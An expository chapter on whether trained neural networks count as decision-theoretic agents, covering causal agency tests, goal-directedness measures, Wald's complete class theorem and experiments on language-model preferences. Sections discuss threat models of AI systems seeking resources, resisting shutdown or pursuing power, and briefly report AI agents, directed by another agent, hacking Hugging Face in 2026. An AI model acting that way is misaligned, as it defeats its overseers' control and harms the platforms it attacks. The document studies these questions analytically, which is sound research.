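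In 2017 Priya Donti, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter compared two ways to train a network that forecast hourly electricity demand. A scheduling program used the forecasts to set the output of generators, and a shortage cost much more than a surplus. The network trained on the scheduling cost led to costs 38.6% lower than one trained on squared forecast error, although its forecasts had a higher squared error. Training on the scheduling cost helps most when a network can't forecast everything well and some errors do little harm to the decision. If the forecasts were exact, both kinds of training would lead to the same schedule.

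Training on the real loss brings back the difficulty that made surrogates necessary. If the predicted time for the first route changes from 24 to 24.1 minutes, the driver still makes the same choice and loses the same number of minutes, so the gradient is zero. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas, who developed an influential version of the method, replaced the real loss with a convex upper bound, which is itself a surrogate. A network trained this way may also need retraining when costs change. If repairs become cheaper, an operator who instead has a forecast of the fault probability needs only a new threshold.

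## What would make a network a decision-theoretic agent

A network trained to pick faster routes may save drivers a great deal of time. But its loss measures time lost by the drivers, and a low loss doesn't show that the network has beliefs about traffic or prefers one arrival time to another. People who call a trained network an agent may mean any of four things.

1. It implements a decision rule. Its inputs are data about an unknown state, and its outputs are actions whose loss depends on that state.
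2. It behaves like an expected-utility maximizer. There is a probability distribution and a utility function under which each of its outputs has the highest expected utility available.
3. It contains beliefs and goals. Some of its internal states carry information about its surroundings, others specify a result to bring about, and together they cause its outputs. Changing only a belief or only a goal changes the outputs accordingly.
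4. It selects outputs for their effects. It produces an output because of what that output will bring about, and it would produce a different one if it had information that the effects had changed.

Even a decision rule is more than a map from inputs to outputs. A function that doubles numbers, for example, becomes a decision rule only when someone acts on its output and can incur a loss as a result.

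### Five test cases

The five cases are a lookup table, which lists an output for every possible input; a thermostat; a spam filter that blocks an email when it estimates the probability of spam at over 90%; a chess engine that compares moves by searching the positions they could lead to; and a language model working as an agent. In the last case, a program carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results to it as text.

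| System | Decision rule | Behaves like an expected-utility maximizer | Contains beliefs and goals | Selects outputs for their effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Yes | Only trivially | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, for room temperature | Barely | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes, for the costs its threshold implies | A belief but no goal | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Roughly, for winning | Yes | Yes, on the board |
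| Language model agent | Yes | Depends on the task | Partly | Often |

An observer can describe each of the five systems as maximizing a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. The next section discusses whether such a description is empty. Other descriptions are more informative. For example, the spam filter's threshold suits a user for whom losing a real email is nine times as bad as reading a spam message.

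Such a description does not settle what is inside the system. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety* that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a world-model with a goal. Suppose two systems each stop a machine that may have a fault, and a needless stop costs 1. The first system puts the chance of a fault at 10% and the cost of a breakdown at 10, while the second puts the chance at 1% and the cost at 100. Stopping has the lower expected loss for both. If both then learn that the chance is really 2%, the first will run the machine and the second will stop it.

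A thermostat has a temperature reading and a setting, which are about the simplest states that could count as a belief and a goal. If someone holds a warm lamp near the sensor, the heater stays off in a cold room, as it would if the thermostat believed the room was warm. But the thermostat has no information about what the heater does. Levine imagines connecting it to an air conditioner instead. The thermostat would then turn on the air conditioner whenever the room got too cold, making the room colder.

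Similarly, the spam filter would keep blocking the same emails even if the mail program began forwarding them to the user's employer.

The chess engine chooses moves by their predicted effects. It stores the position, scores the positions that might follow, and picks the move that leads to the best score. A lookup table listing the engine's move in every position would be impossibly large in practice, but it would play identical games. If a programmer then changed the rules used in the search, the engine would adapt its moves to the new rules, while the table would still list the old moves.

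### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) develops a test for whether a system selects outputs for their effects. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or decision rule, if its actions affected the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

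0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter now moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is very good at blocking water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

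The test also distinguishes ends from means. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese.

A thermostat by itself fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently for an air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take a similar view of reinforcement learning, in which a computer adjusts a network to earn a high numerical reward. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different network in a different environment, but the finished network generally is not, because its parameters no longer change.

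By the same reasoning, the process that trains a spam filter is an agent with respect to the loss. If someone swaps the labels, training produces the opposite filter. In empirical risk minimization, then, the training process, not the network, selects outputs for their effects on the loss. Language models complicate this division because they can respond to a change in an action's effects without any change to their parameters. A model that reads in its instructions that a command now deletes files instead of copying them may choose another command.

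The test has several weaknesses. It requires experiments that change how the world works and a system that can find out about the changes. Kenton and colleagues' proof that the procedure identifies agents correctly assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility under every such change, so it cannot establish that a real network does so. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as what the mouse values.

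### A measure of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how closely a system behaves like an expected-utility maximizer. The measure is based on how much better an observer can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

The observer needs a prediction for agents that pursue the goal imperfectly. For a single choice, the probability of action d is taken to be proportional to exp(β · E[U | d]), where E[U | d] is the expected utility of d and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes almost certain. The score for a choice among n actions is

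max over β of E[ln P_β(d)] − ln(1/n)

where the average is over the system's actual choices.

In a simple example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best β gives a predicted frequency of exactly 80%, and the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

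A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. For the same reason, the thermostat gets the full score with a heater, when it always takes the better of its two actions for keeping the room at the set temperature, and still gets it when rewired to an air conditioner, when it always takes the worse one. That rewiring is what makes it fail Kenton and colleagues' test. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give negative scores to systems that do worse than random.

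Any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of producing its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal little. The measure becomes informative when the utility function concerns something else, such as where the mouse ends up. Even then, the score depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small simulated world from one square to four, the score of the best policy for the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it.

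Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no such measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They point out that a mouse's behaviour in one maze is consistent with wanting a particular piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or wanting to stop being hungry. In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese and every route leads into it, so a mouse seeking the black hole behaves like one wandering at random. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

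These examples show that behaviour often does not determine the goal, but they do not fully support the conclusion. Once an observer has chosen the variables, how well the goal predicts the mouse's choices is a matter of fact. People concerned about safety can also choose variables that matter to them, such as whether a system remains switched on. A more serious limitation, which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, is that the score describes behaviour only in the situations the observer has sampled.

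### Beliefs inside a language model

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether beliefs and goals produce its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a maze drawn in text, one move at a time.

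The researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is in each square from the numbers inside the model. It was right for roughly 70% of squares. On average it located the model's own position and the goal to within two squares, but it was less reliable about walls. The model's moves were optimal on the map decoded by the probe 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that many errors came from the model representing the maze incorrectly. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since there are only four possible moves. About 87% of the moves were optimal in the real maze, slightly more than on the decoded map, so the probe recovered at best an imprecise version of whatever guides the model.

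Altering a belief should also change behaviour. The researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model's position was different. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Altering a single layer at the places where the probe had read the map had no effect. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the model holds information about the maze than that the decoded map causes its moves.

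Another of their experiments resembles Kenton and colleagues' test. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. Whether the model picked up the key thus depended largely on what the key would do. But 75% of its mistaken moves in the maze without a door were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games.

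### Utility maximizers and active predictors

Beliefs and goals need not take the form they have in Savage's theory. Levine compares the expected-utility maximizer with the active predictor, a model of agency from theoretical neuroscience. An active predictor's goal is a probability distribution g over the observations it would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x is −ln g(x), which is high for observations that g makes improbable. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest value of

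expected surprise − expected information about the hidden state of the world

Suppose g assigns a probability of 90% to a warm room and 10% to a cold one. The surprise is then about 0.1 for a warm room and 2.3 for a cold one. If switching on the heater gives an 80% chance of a warm room, and leaving it off gives 30%, the expected surprise is 0.54 with the heater on and 1.64 with it off. Leaving aside the value of information, the agent switches the heater on. An expected-utility maximizer with utility ln g(x) would do the same, so the two agents differ only in the information term. A utility maximizer values information if it can improve a later choice or if its utility function rewards knowing things. An active predictor would check a thermometer even if it had no choices left to make.

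Surprise has the same formula as the log loss used to train language models, but the two are minimized differently. Training changes the forecast to fit a fixed text, while an active predictor also changes the world to fit g. If g were only the agent's forecast, the agent could minimize surprise by staying in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. A network that forecasts well therefore still needs a goal, and a way of choosing actions that serve it, to be an active predictor.

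### Which senses matter for alignment

A definition of agency is relevant to alignment if knowing that a system meets it gives a reason to expect worrying behaviour. The main worries are that a system will acquire resources, resist shutdown or modification, or pursue a goal in situations unlike those in training.

Implementing a decision rule gives no such reason. A lookup table may contain a command that deletes a company's backups, and running that command would do damage. But if the command failed, the table would not search for another way to delete them.

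Describing a system as an expected-utility maximizer predicts its behaviour only in situations where the description still holds. A utility function that favours comfortable rooms predicts a thermostat's behaviour very well until someone connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater. The utility function must also cover outcomes beyond the system's own outputs if it is to predict how the system will act with regard to resources or shutdown.

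Beliefs and goals that cause behaviour are a better basis for predicting what a system will do in new situations. In the example of the two systems that stop a machine, an observer who knows what each system believes and values can predict which one will change its action when the chance of a fault changes. This works only if the goal stays the same in the new situation. A later section covers whether training produces such goals.

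To seek resources or resist shutdown as a means to a goal, a system must select outputs for their effects. It must also have information about resources or shutdown, actions that affect them, and a goal that these actions serve better than the alternatives. A chess engine selects moves for their effects, and it loses if someone switches it off during a game, but it will never guard the power switch because its search covers only moves on the board.

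A language model agent can easily meet the first two conditions, since its training text covers computers, money and shutdown, and its commands may affect all of them. It can also acquire goals while it works. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Levine reports that another AI agent, not a human, had given them this goal. Predicting what such a system will do therefore requires knowing what it reads as well as how its developers trained it.

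### What an argument about power-seeking assumes

Some researchers argue that one can predict power-seeking without knowing a system's goal, because power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) formalizes this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In his simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can bring about everything it could before and something else as well. He represents ignorance about the agent's goal by drawing its utility function at random, favouring no outcome over another.

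Suppose that shutdown leads to outcome A. An agent that stays on can do nothing, which also leads to A, or act to bring about B. If the two outcomes never have equal utility, half of all such agents prefer B and stay on. The other half prefer A, which they can get either way. Tarsney assumes that agents choose at random between equally good options, so half of this second group also stay on, and three quarters of all the agents avoid shutdown.

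Many real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others, and then the argument may yield no prediction. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes, with utility 1 for good ones and 0 for bad ones. It can either rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If only one outcome is bad, the first option has an expected utility of 1 and the second 5/6. If only one is good, the first gives 1/3 and the second 1/2. Predicting which option a random agent will probably choose therefore requires knowing which kind of utility function is more common. The argument is more informative when an agent has a chance to gain nearly absolute power, since that is useful for almost any goal.

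Expected-utility maximization is a premise of this argument, and Tarsney calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption". He is sceptical of justifying it on the grounds that training removes any agent that accepts sure losses, as the victim of a money pump does, until only expected-utility maximizers remain. He does not mention networks, losses or gradient descent in his proofs, or argue that the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws. The result is that if training produces an expected-utility maximizer, and ignorance is the right attitude to its goals, then it will tend to seek power in certain choices.

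An earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) also assumes that agents act optimally. It shows that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that shuts down can reach no other state. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this result depends on how the states are defined. If the single shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, most reward assignments favour going there.

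Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. Tarsney answers this kind of objection by arguing that, if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it. But developers know something about a language model's training. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence against treating its goals as random, though an answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a model will do when it works as an agent.

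## Whether good performance implies a prior and a utility function

Tarsney's argument assumes an agent that already maximizes expected utility. Wald's complete class theorem seems to give a reason to expect such agents, because it implies that any decision rule that no other rule dominates is the best rule for some prior. Training removes functions with a high loss, so it might seem that a network that performs well enough must act as if it had a prior and a utility function, even if nobody designed it to.

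### Wald's complete class theorem

In its simplest form, the theorem requires finitely many states, observations and actions, and a decision maker who may choose between rules at random. Then

- every admissible rule is a Bayes decision rule for some prior, and
- every Bayes rule for a prior that gives each state a positive probability is admissible.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1951) treated this finite case in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, and Rougier (2015) gives a modern proof in *Statistical Decision Theory*.

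The second statement is easier to prove. A rule that dominated the Bayes rule would have lower risk in at least one state and no higher risk in the others. Since every state has a positive probability, its expected loss would also be lower, which is impossible because the Bayes rule minimizes expected loss. The argument fails if a state has probability zero. Suppose the operator can fit a free guard that halves the damage from a fault. An operator who is certain that the machine is sound expects the same loss with or without the guard, so running the machine without it is a Bayes rule, even though running it with the guard dominates.

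For the first statement, one can draw the proof for the machine problem on paper.

1. Plot each rule as a point, with its risk for a sound machine on the horizontal axis and its risk for a faulty one on the vertical axis. Always running is at (0, 10), always stopping at (1, 0), following the alarm at (0.1, 2) and opposing it at (0.9, 8). Choosing between two rules at random gives a point on the line between them, so the achievable points fill the four-sided figure with these corners. The figure is convex, because it contains every such line.
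2. A rule is admissible if no achievable point is lower on one axis without being higher on the other. The admissible rules therefore form the lower-left edge of the figure, which runs from always running to following the alarm and on to always stopping.
3. Take any rule on this edge. The points that would dominate it form a region below and to the left, which is also convex and has no point in common with the figure. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. Here the line passes through the rule's own point, and no achievable point lies on its lower-left side.
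4. The line has the equation a·R(sound) + b·R(faulty) = c. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the region of dominating points extends without limit downwards and to the left. Dividing the equation by a + b turns them into two probabilities that add up to 1. The left-hand side is then the expected loss under these probabilities, and no achievable rule has a lower one. The rule is therefore a Bayes rule, and the slope of the line gives its prior.

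With three states the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane, but the steps are the same.

The minimax operator stops at every alarm and about two times in three when the alarm is silent. This rule lies on the part of the edge between following the alarm and always stopping. Moving along that part towards always stopping raises the risk for a sound machine by 0.9 in total and lowers the risk for a faulty one by 2. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected loss stays constant along it when 0.9(1 − p) = 2p, which gives p = 9/29, or about 0.31. An operator who refuses to use a prior thus picks a rule that is also optimal for someone who puts the chance of a fault at 31%. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* prove more generally that a Bayes rule with the same risk in every state is minimax, because a rule with a smaller worst-case risk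 would also have a smaller average risk under the same prior.

Following the alarm is the rule at a corner of the edge, so many lines touch the figure there. Their slopes correspond to every prior between about 1.2% and 31%. Someone who watches the operator follow the alarm can infer only that the prior is in that range.

An inadmissible rule is worse than some other rule but, as Rougier warns, not necessarily worse than a given admissible one. Ignoring the alarm and tossing a coin is inadmissible, with a risk of 0.5 if there is no fault and 5 if there is. Always running is admissible, with risks of 0 and 10. If the chance of a fault is 20%, the coin loses 1.4 on average and always running loses 2.

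### Infinitely many states

Suppose a statistician estimates a quantity that could be any number, using one measurement with a noise variance of 1, and the loss is the squared error. The most natural rule is to report the measurement itself, and this rule is admissible. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes estimate is τ²/(1 + τ²) times the measurement. This factor is 1/2 when τ² is 1 and 0.99 when τ² is 99, and it approaches 1 as the prior spreads out but never reaches it. Reporting the measurement is therefore a limit of Bayes rules, but it is not a Bayes rule itself, because no other prior makes the measurement the Bayes estimate either.

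*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) explains that Wald's theorems for infinite problems need strong assumptions about compactness and continuity, and that without them some admissible rules are not Bayes. The link between admissibility and Bayes optimality can fail even when a finite list of numbers describes the state, as *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (2016) notes. Duanmu and colleagues restore the link by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In their version, roughly, a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes for a prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal probability.

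Machine learning needs such an extension because the state of nature in Haussler's framework is an entire distribution of examples. But a prior with some infinitesimal probabilities is harder to regard as anyone's opinion than a 31% chance of a fault is.

### Demski's argument for expected utility

In *Complete Class* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed the complete class theorem as a foundation for expected-utility theory. The usual foundations include the money pump and the Dutch book, a set of bets that someone with inconsistent probabilities would accept but that is guaranteed to lose money. Demski objects that both concern hypothetical dealings with an exploiter, and that someone who cares only about results has no reason to adjust real decisions to imaginary bets. The theorem concerns losses in the decision at hand. Manski had earlier made much the same complaint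 about hypothetical choices. He also dismissed the complete class theorem, but Demski thinks it answers Manski's complaint.

The argument has five premises.

1. There are finitely many states, observations and actions.
2. The agent has a loss for each action in each state.
3. The agent knows how probable each observation is in each state.
4. The agent can choose at random between rules.
5. The agent never uses a rule that another rule dominates.

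It follows that the agent chooses as if it were minimizing expected loss under some prior.

The requirement of finitely many actions came out of a dispute in the post's comments. Demski had first written that an admissible rule is Bayes for a prior with no zeros. A commenter, jessicata, gave the counterexample of a forecaster who reports a probability of 0 for heads under squared-error loss. This forecast is admissible because every other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails, but it is optimal only for someone certain of tails. Demski conceded the point. With finitely many actions, the lower edge consists of straight pieces, so one can always tilt the line enough to make every probability positive. The forecaster, however, can report any number between 0 and 1, so the edge is a curve, and the only line that fits at its end gives heads a probability of zero.

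Randomization is necessary because without it the achievable points need not form a convex set. In Demski's example, a safe action has utility 2 in both of two states, a second action has utilities 1 and 10, and a third has 10 and 1. Neither alternative dominates the safe action, yet no prior makes the safe action the best choice. Choosing between the two alternatives with a fair coin gives an expected utility of 5.5 in each state, so this randomized choice dominates the safe action.

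Demski recognized that an argument for using probabilities should not assume them. So he tried to derive the losses from rankings of outcomes, and to replace the probabilities in a random choice with physical coins that are part of the state. For the third premise, he made each state also specify the observation. The machine problem then has four states: sound or faulty, with or without an alarm.

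In the machine problem, this repair makes every rule admissible, including opposing the alarm and tossing a coin, so the fifth premise excludes nothing. Let s be the operator's probability of stopping when the alarm is silent. In the states where the alarm is silent, the risk is s if the machine is sound and 10(1 − s) if it is faulty. Any change in s raises one of these risks and lowers the other, and the same is true of the probability of stopping after an alarm. Each rule is also optimal for some prior. For opposing the alarm, one such prior has the alarm usually sounding for sound machines. Opposing the alarm was irrational because the alarm was known to be mostly reliable, and the repair removes this knowledge from the problem. The same thing can happen whenever the list of states includes one in which a foolish action gives a good result.

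Even if all five premises hold, the theorem assumes that the agent cares about average losses, because Wald's risk is already an average. It also does not show that someone who has a prior should use it. An operator who believes that 5% of machines are faulty but stops them all is following an admissible rule, which would be optimal for anyone who put the chance of a fault above 31%. Under the operator's own prior, the expected loss is 0.95 per machine, instead of the 0.195 they would get by using it.

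### Are trained networks admissible?

The answer depends on whether the decision rule is the trained network or the procedure that trained it. Suppose the rule is the network, the possible states are all distributions of examples, and every error has the same loss. Then a network that labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat is admissible, because it makes no mistakes in a world where the labels are swapped, and any different classifier makes some there. Admissibility in this sense therefore implies nothing about how well the network was trained.

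If the rule is the training procedure, admissibility is a real constraint, but engineers seldom have proof that their procedure is admissible. The James–Stein estimator shows that empirical risk minimization can be inadmissible even in a very simple problem.

The best case for admissibility is the Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of one value for each and averages its output over that distribution. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Coulson and Wells, 2026) studies such networks in the James–Stein problem of estimating p unrelated averages. Reporting the measurements unchanged has a risk of p in every state, and no rule has a smaller worst-case risk. The prior treats the p averages as the outputs of a network whose weights are drawn from normal distributions with fixed variances. The resulting Bayes rule shrinks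 all the measurements towards zero.

For example, the outputs of a single-layer network have a normal distribution, and if their variance is 1, the rule halves every measurement. With five averages, the risk is then 1.25 plus a quarter of the sum of their squares. If all the averages are 0, the risk is 1.25, compared with 5 for reporting the measurements, but if each average is 2, it is 6.25. Coulson and Wells prove that at any depth the rule's risk exceeds p for large enough averages, though with more layers the averages must be larger before this happens. If the variance itself has a suitable distribution that allows very large values, the rule is both minimax and admissible for five or more averages.

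With fixed variances, the rule is admissible because it is the only Bayes rule for its prior, but it is not minimax. Reporting the measurements is minimax, but it is inadmissible when there are three or more averages. Doing well by one of Wald's standards therefore doesn't guarantee doing well by another. These theorems also concern exact averaging over all parameter values in one simple problem. They do not carry over to an ordinary network, which has a single setting of its parameters, found by gradient descent.

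### Whose loss is it?

The theorem takes a table of losses as given, and its proof doesn't require those losses to belong to whatever implements the rule. Suppose an engineer connects the alarm to a switch that cuts the machine's power. The switch follows the alarm, which is admissible under the operator's losses. A saboteur has the same losses as the operator for a sound machine, but loses 10 when a faulty machine stops and nothing when it runs. Under the saboteur's losses, always running the machine has zero risk in both states and dominates the switch. The same switch is therefore a Bayes rule under the operator's losses and a dominated rule under the saboteur's, and nothing about its wiring makes either table of losses its own.

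A network is in the same position if the only evidence is its low loss. Engineers chose the loss function, and the theorem relates the network's outputs to that function. To say that the network itself has this loss function, one would need evidence that something inside it represents the function or works to reduce the loss.

### Is a prior read off behaviour a belief?

jessicata's other criticism of Demski was that the theorem gives a "rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure". The minimax operator is a good example. At a fault probability of 31%, stopping, following the alarm and every mixture of the two have the same expected loss, so the prior does not explain why the operator stops after silence two times in three. The operator got that figure by making the two risks equal. Demski replied that he basically agreed.

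Kuzmics (2017) makes a similar point for economics in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*. People who use Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected-utility theory, for instance because they are cautious when probabilities are unknown. Yet they always choose as if maximizing expected utility under some prior, even if they use minimax.

Whether a difference in preferences is visible can depend on how people make their choices. Economists showed in 1992 that an investor who dislikes unknown probabilities may refuse either to buy or to sell an asset over a wide range of prices, which no expected-utility maximizer would do. In that model, the investor sees the price before choosing. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) instead have investors submit limit orders, instructions to trade if the price reaches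 a certain level. In such a market, some expected-utility maximizer would behave the same way as an investor who dislikes unknown probabilities. Like Wald's decision rules, limit orders commit a person to a plan before the data arrive.

One can still distinguish a belief from a rationalization by changing the problem. Suppose the loss from running a faulty machine doubles to 20. An operator who believes that 31% of machines are faulty has no reason to change that belief. The minimax operator equalizes the risks again, and the prior that fits the new rule is about 18%, the solution of 0.9(1 − p) = 4p. If instead the alarm improves so that it misses only one fault in ten, the fitted prior rises to about 47%. The fitted prior is not an estimate of how often machines break, because it changes with the losses and the alarm's accuracy.

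Nehring (2016) says the official purpose of a representation theorem is to redescribe a class of behaviour compactly, not to explain it. The redescription may suggest a psychological explanation, but evidence for that explanation has to come from elsewhere. For networks, it could come from interventions like those in the previous section, or from comparing a model's stated beliefs with its actions, which the next section discusses.

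### Prior and loss cannot be separated

Two systems in the previous section stopped the same machine for different reasons, so a system's choices may not reveal what it believes even if it really does minimize expected loss. Suppose one operator puts the odds of a fault at 1 to 19 and the loss from running a faulty machine at 10. Another puts the odds at 2 to 19 and the loss at 5. Both have a loss of 1 for stopping a sound machine. To compare running with stopping, each operator multiplies the odds by the loss:

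- 1 × 10 against 19 × 1
- 2 × 5 against 19 × 1

Because the products are the same, the two operators choose the same rule from any set. They also respond alike to new evidence if they agree on how reliable it is. An alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 8, because it is eight times as likely to go off for a faulty machine as for a sound one. Both operators now compare 80 with 19 and stop.

The statistician Herman Rubin proved in 1987 that this problem is general. *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) reports that Rubin wanted axioms weak enough to permit a consistent alternative to Bayesian decision making. His axioms concern what a person chooses from each set of options, and assume the person can randomize. The attempt failed because anyone who satisfies the axioms still maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, one for each state. However, the weights need not be probabilities.

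The reason is that choices within a state fix the utility for that state, Uᵢ, only up to its zero point and its unit. Multiplying it by a positive number αᵢ changes none of those choices. If the state has probability πᵢ, overall utility is

U = Σᵢ πᵢ · αᵢ · Uᵢ

Only the products πᵢαᵢ affect behaviour, so a person's choices don't provide a common unit for measuring utility in two different states of the world. Rubin compared this difficulty to that of a group decision, where there is no common unit for measuring how much two people want something.

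The problem remains in Savage's theorem, even though the theorem gives exactly one prior. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that this uniqueness depends on a convention that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Savage's axioms require only that consequences keep the same ranking in every state. If $100 is worth twice as much to the operator when the machine is broken, a theorist who ignores this will overstate the operator's odds of a fault by a factor of two, and no choice between bets will reveal the mistake.

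The difference shows once both operators learn the true probability from a source they trust. Similarly, an AI system could avoid a dangerous action because it overestimates the danger or because it cares about the harm. Correcting its information would make it less cautious only in the first case.

### Does everything maximize some utility function?

A common objection to describing systems with utility functions is that the description is empty, because any behavior maximizes a utility function that rewards it. Even the victim of a money pump maximizes a utility function that rewards exchanges. If this objection is right, calling a network an expected-utility maximizer does not rule out any behavior.

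The charge is correct as long as the theorist may choose the outcomes after seeing the behaviour. It is much weaker once the outcomes are fixed. Suppose a system must choose one item from every pair in a set, and the utility function may depend only on the items. With three items, six of the eight possible patterns of choice fit a ranking, so a system that tossed a coin for each pair would look coherent three times in four. With ten items, only about one pattern in ten million fits a ranking, so a consistent set of choices is real evidence of a stable order.

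A utility function fitted to past choices may fail to predict new ones. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) accept the philosophers' complaint that such representations "come cheap", but reply that the preferences must extend to cases not used to fit the function. People concerned about safety also need the preferences to extend to new cases.

The two replies show how to test whether a particular system has stable preferences, but they don't show that good performance implies a prior and a utility function. A low training loss is not a substitute for the test.

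### Measuring the preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 510. They fitted a utility function to the choices and found that the preferences were largely transitive and stable, and more coherent in more capable models. They concluded that value systems emerge in these models without anyone designing them, and that developers should measure and control these values.

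Ajayi and colleagues tested this conclusion by varying the outcomes. They took statements from Mazeika's list and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome good or bad and three with more. After discarding sets whose order was unclear, they had 100 "ladders", each made up of an original statement and its six variants. They compared every statement in a ladder with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and reversed the order of the two options in half of the trials. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B, so its rate of choosing the ladder's statement should never fall as the statement gets better.

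They report the share of the resulting curves that never fall for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, and the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. Mini, the middle-sized model, was the most coherent both with and without reasoning, which is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with capability.

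The test is strict, since a single small dip makes a whole curve fail, but it lets flat curves pass. A model that always chose the first option shown would pick the ladder's statement half the time at every step and score 100%. Ajayi and colleagues therefore need their additional measures, which include the overall trend and how well a fitted utility function predicts choices on the 20% of pairs they held back. Their results are compatible with a weaker form of Mazeika's finding, that a model may rank very different outcomes consistently and still be erratic about small improvements.

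How the researcher asks the question matters too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), a paper from July, starts from the fact that a model that answers with a single token computes a score u for each option and picks option a with probability

e^u(a) / Σ_b e^u(b)

This is the formula of a random-utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in the 1970s. The match alone is not evidence of preferences, because it holds for any scores, including those of an untrained network. The scores are utilities only if they depend on the options themselves and not on how the researcher presents them. The paper tests this before it estimates any preferences. The models responded to the economic content of the options as textbook rational agents would, but their choices also depended on features that should be irrelevant, such as details of how the researcher elicited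 the choice.

Suppose, for example, that a model's score for a safe investment is 0.5 higher than for a risky one, and whichever option comes first gets an extra 1. The model then picks the safe investment 82% of the time when it comes first and 38% of the time when it comes second. The average over both orders is 60%, which fits a utility function that favors the safe investment. But a user who asks only once gets an answer that depends mostly on the order.

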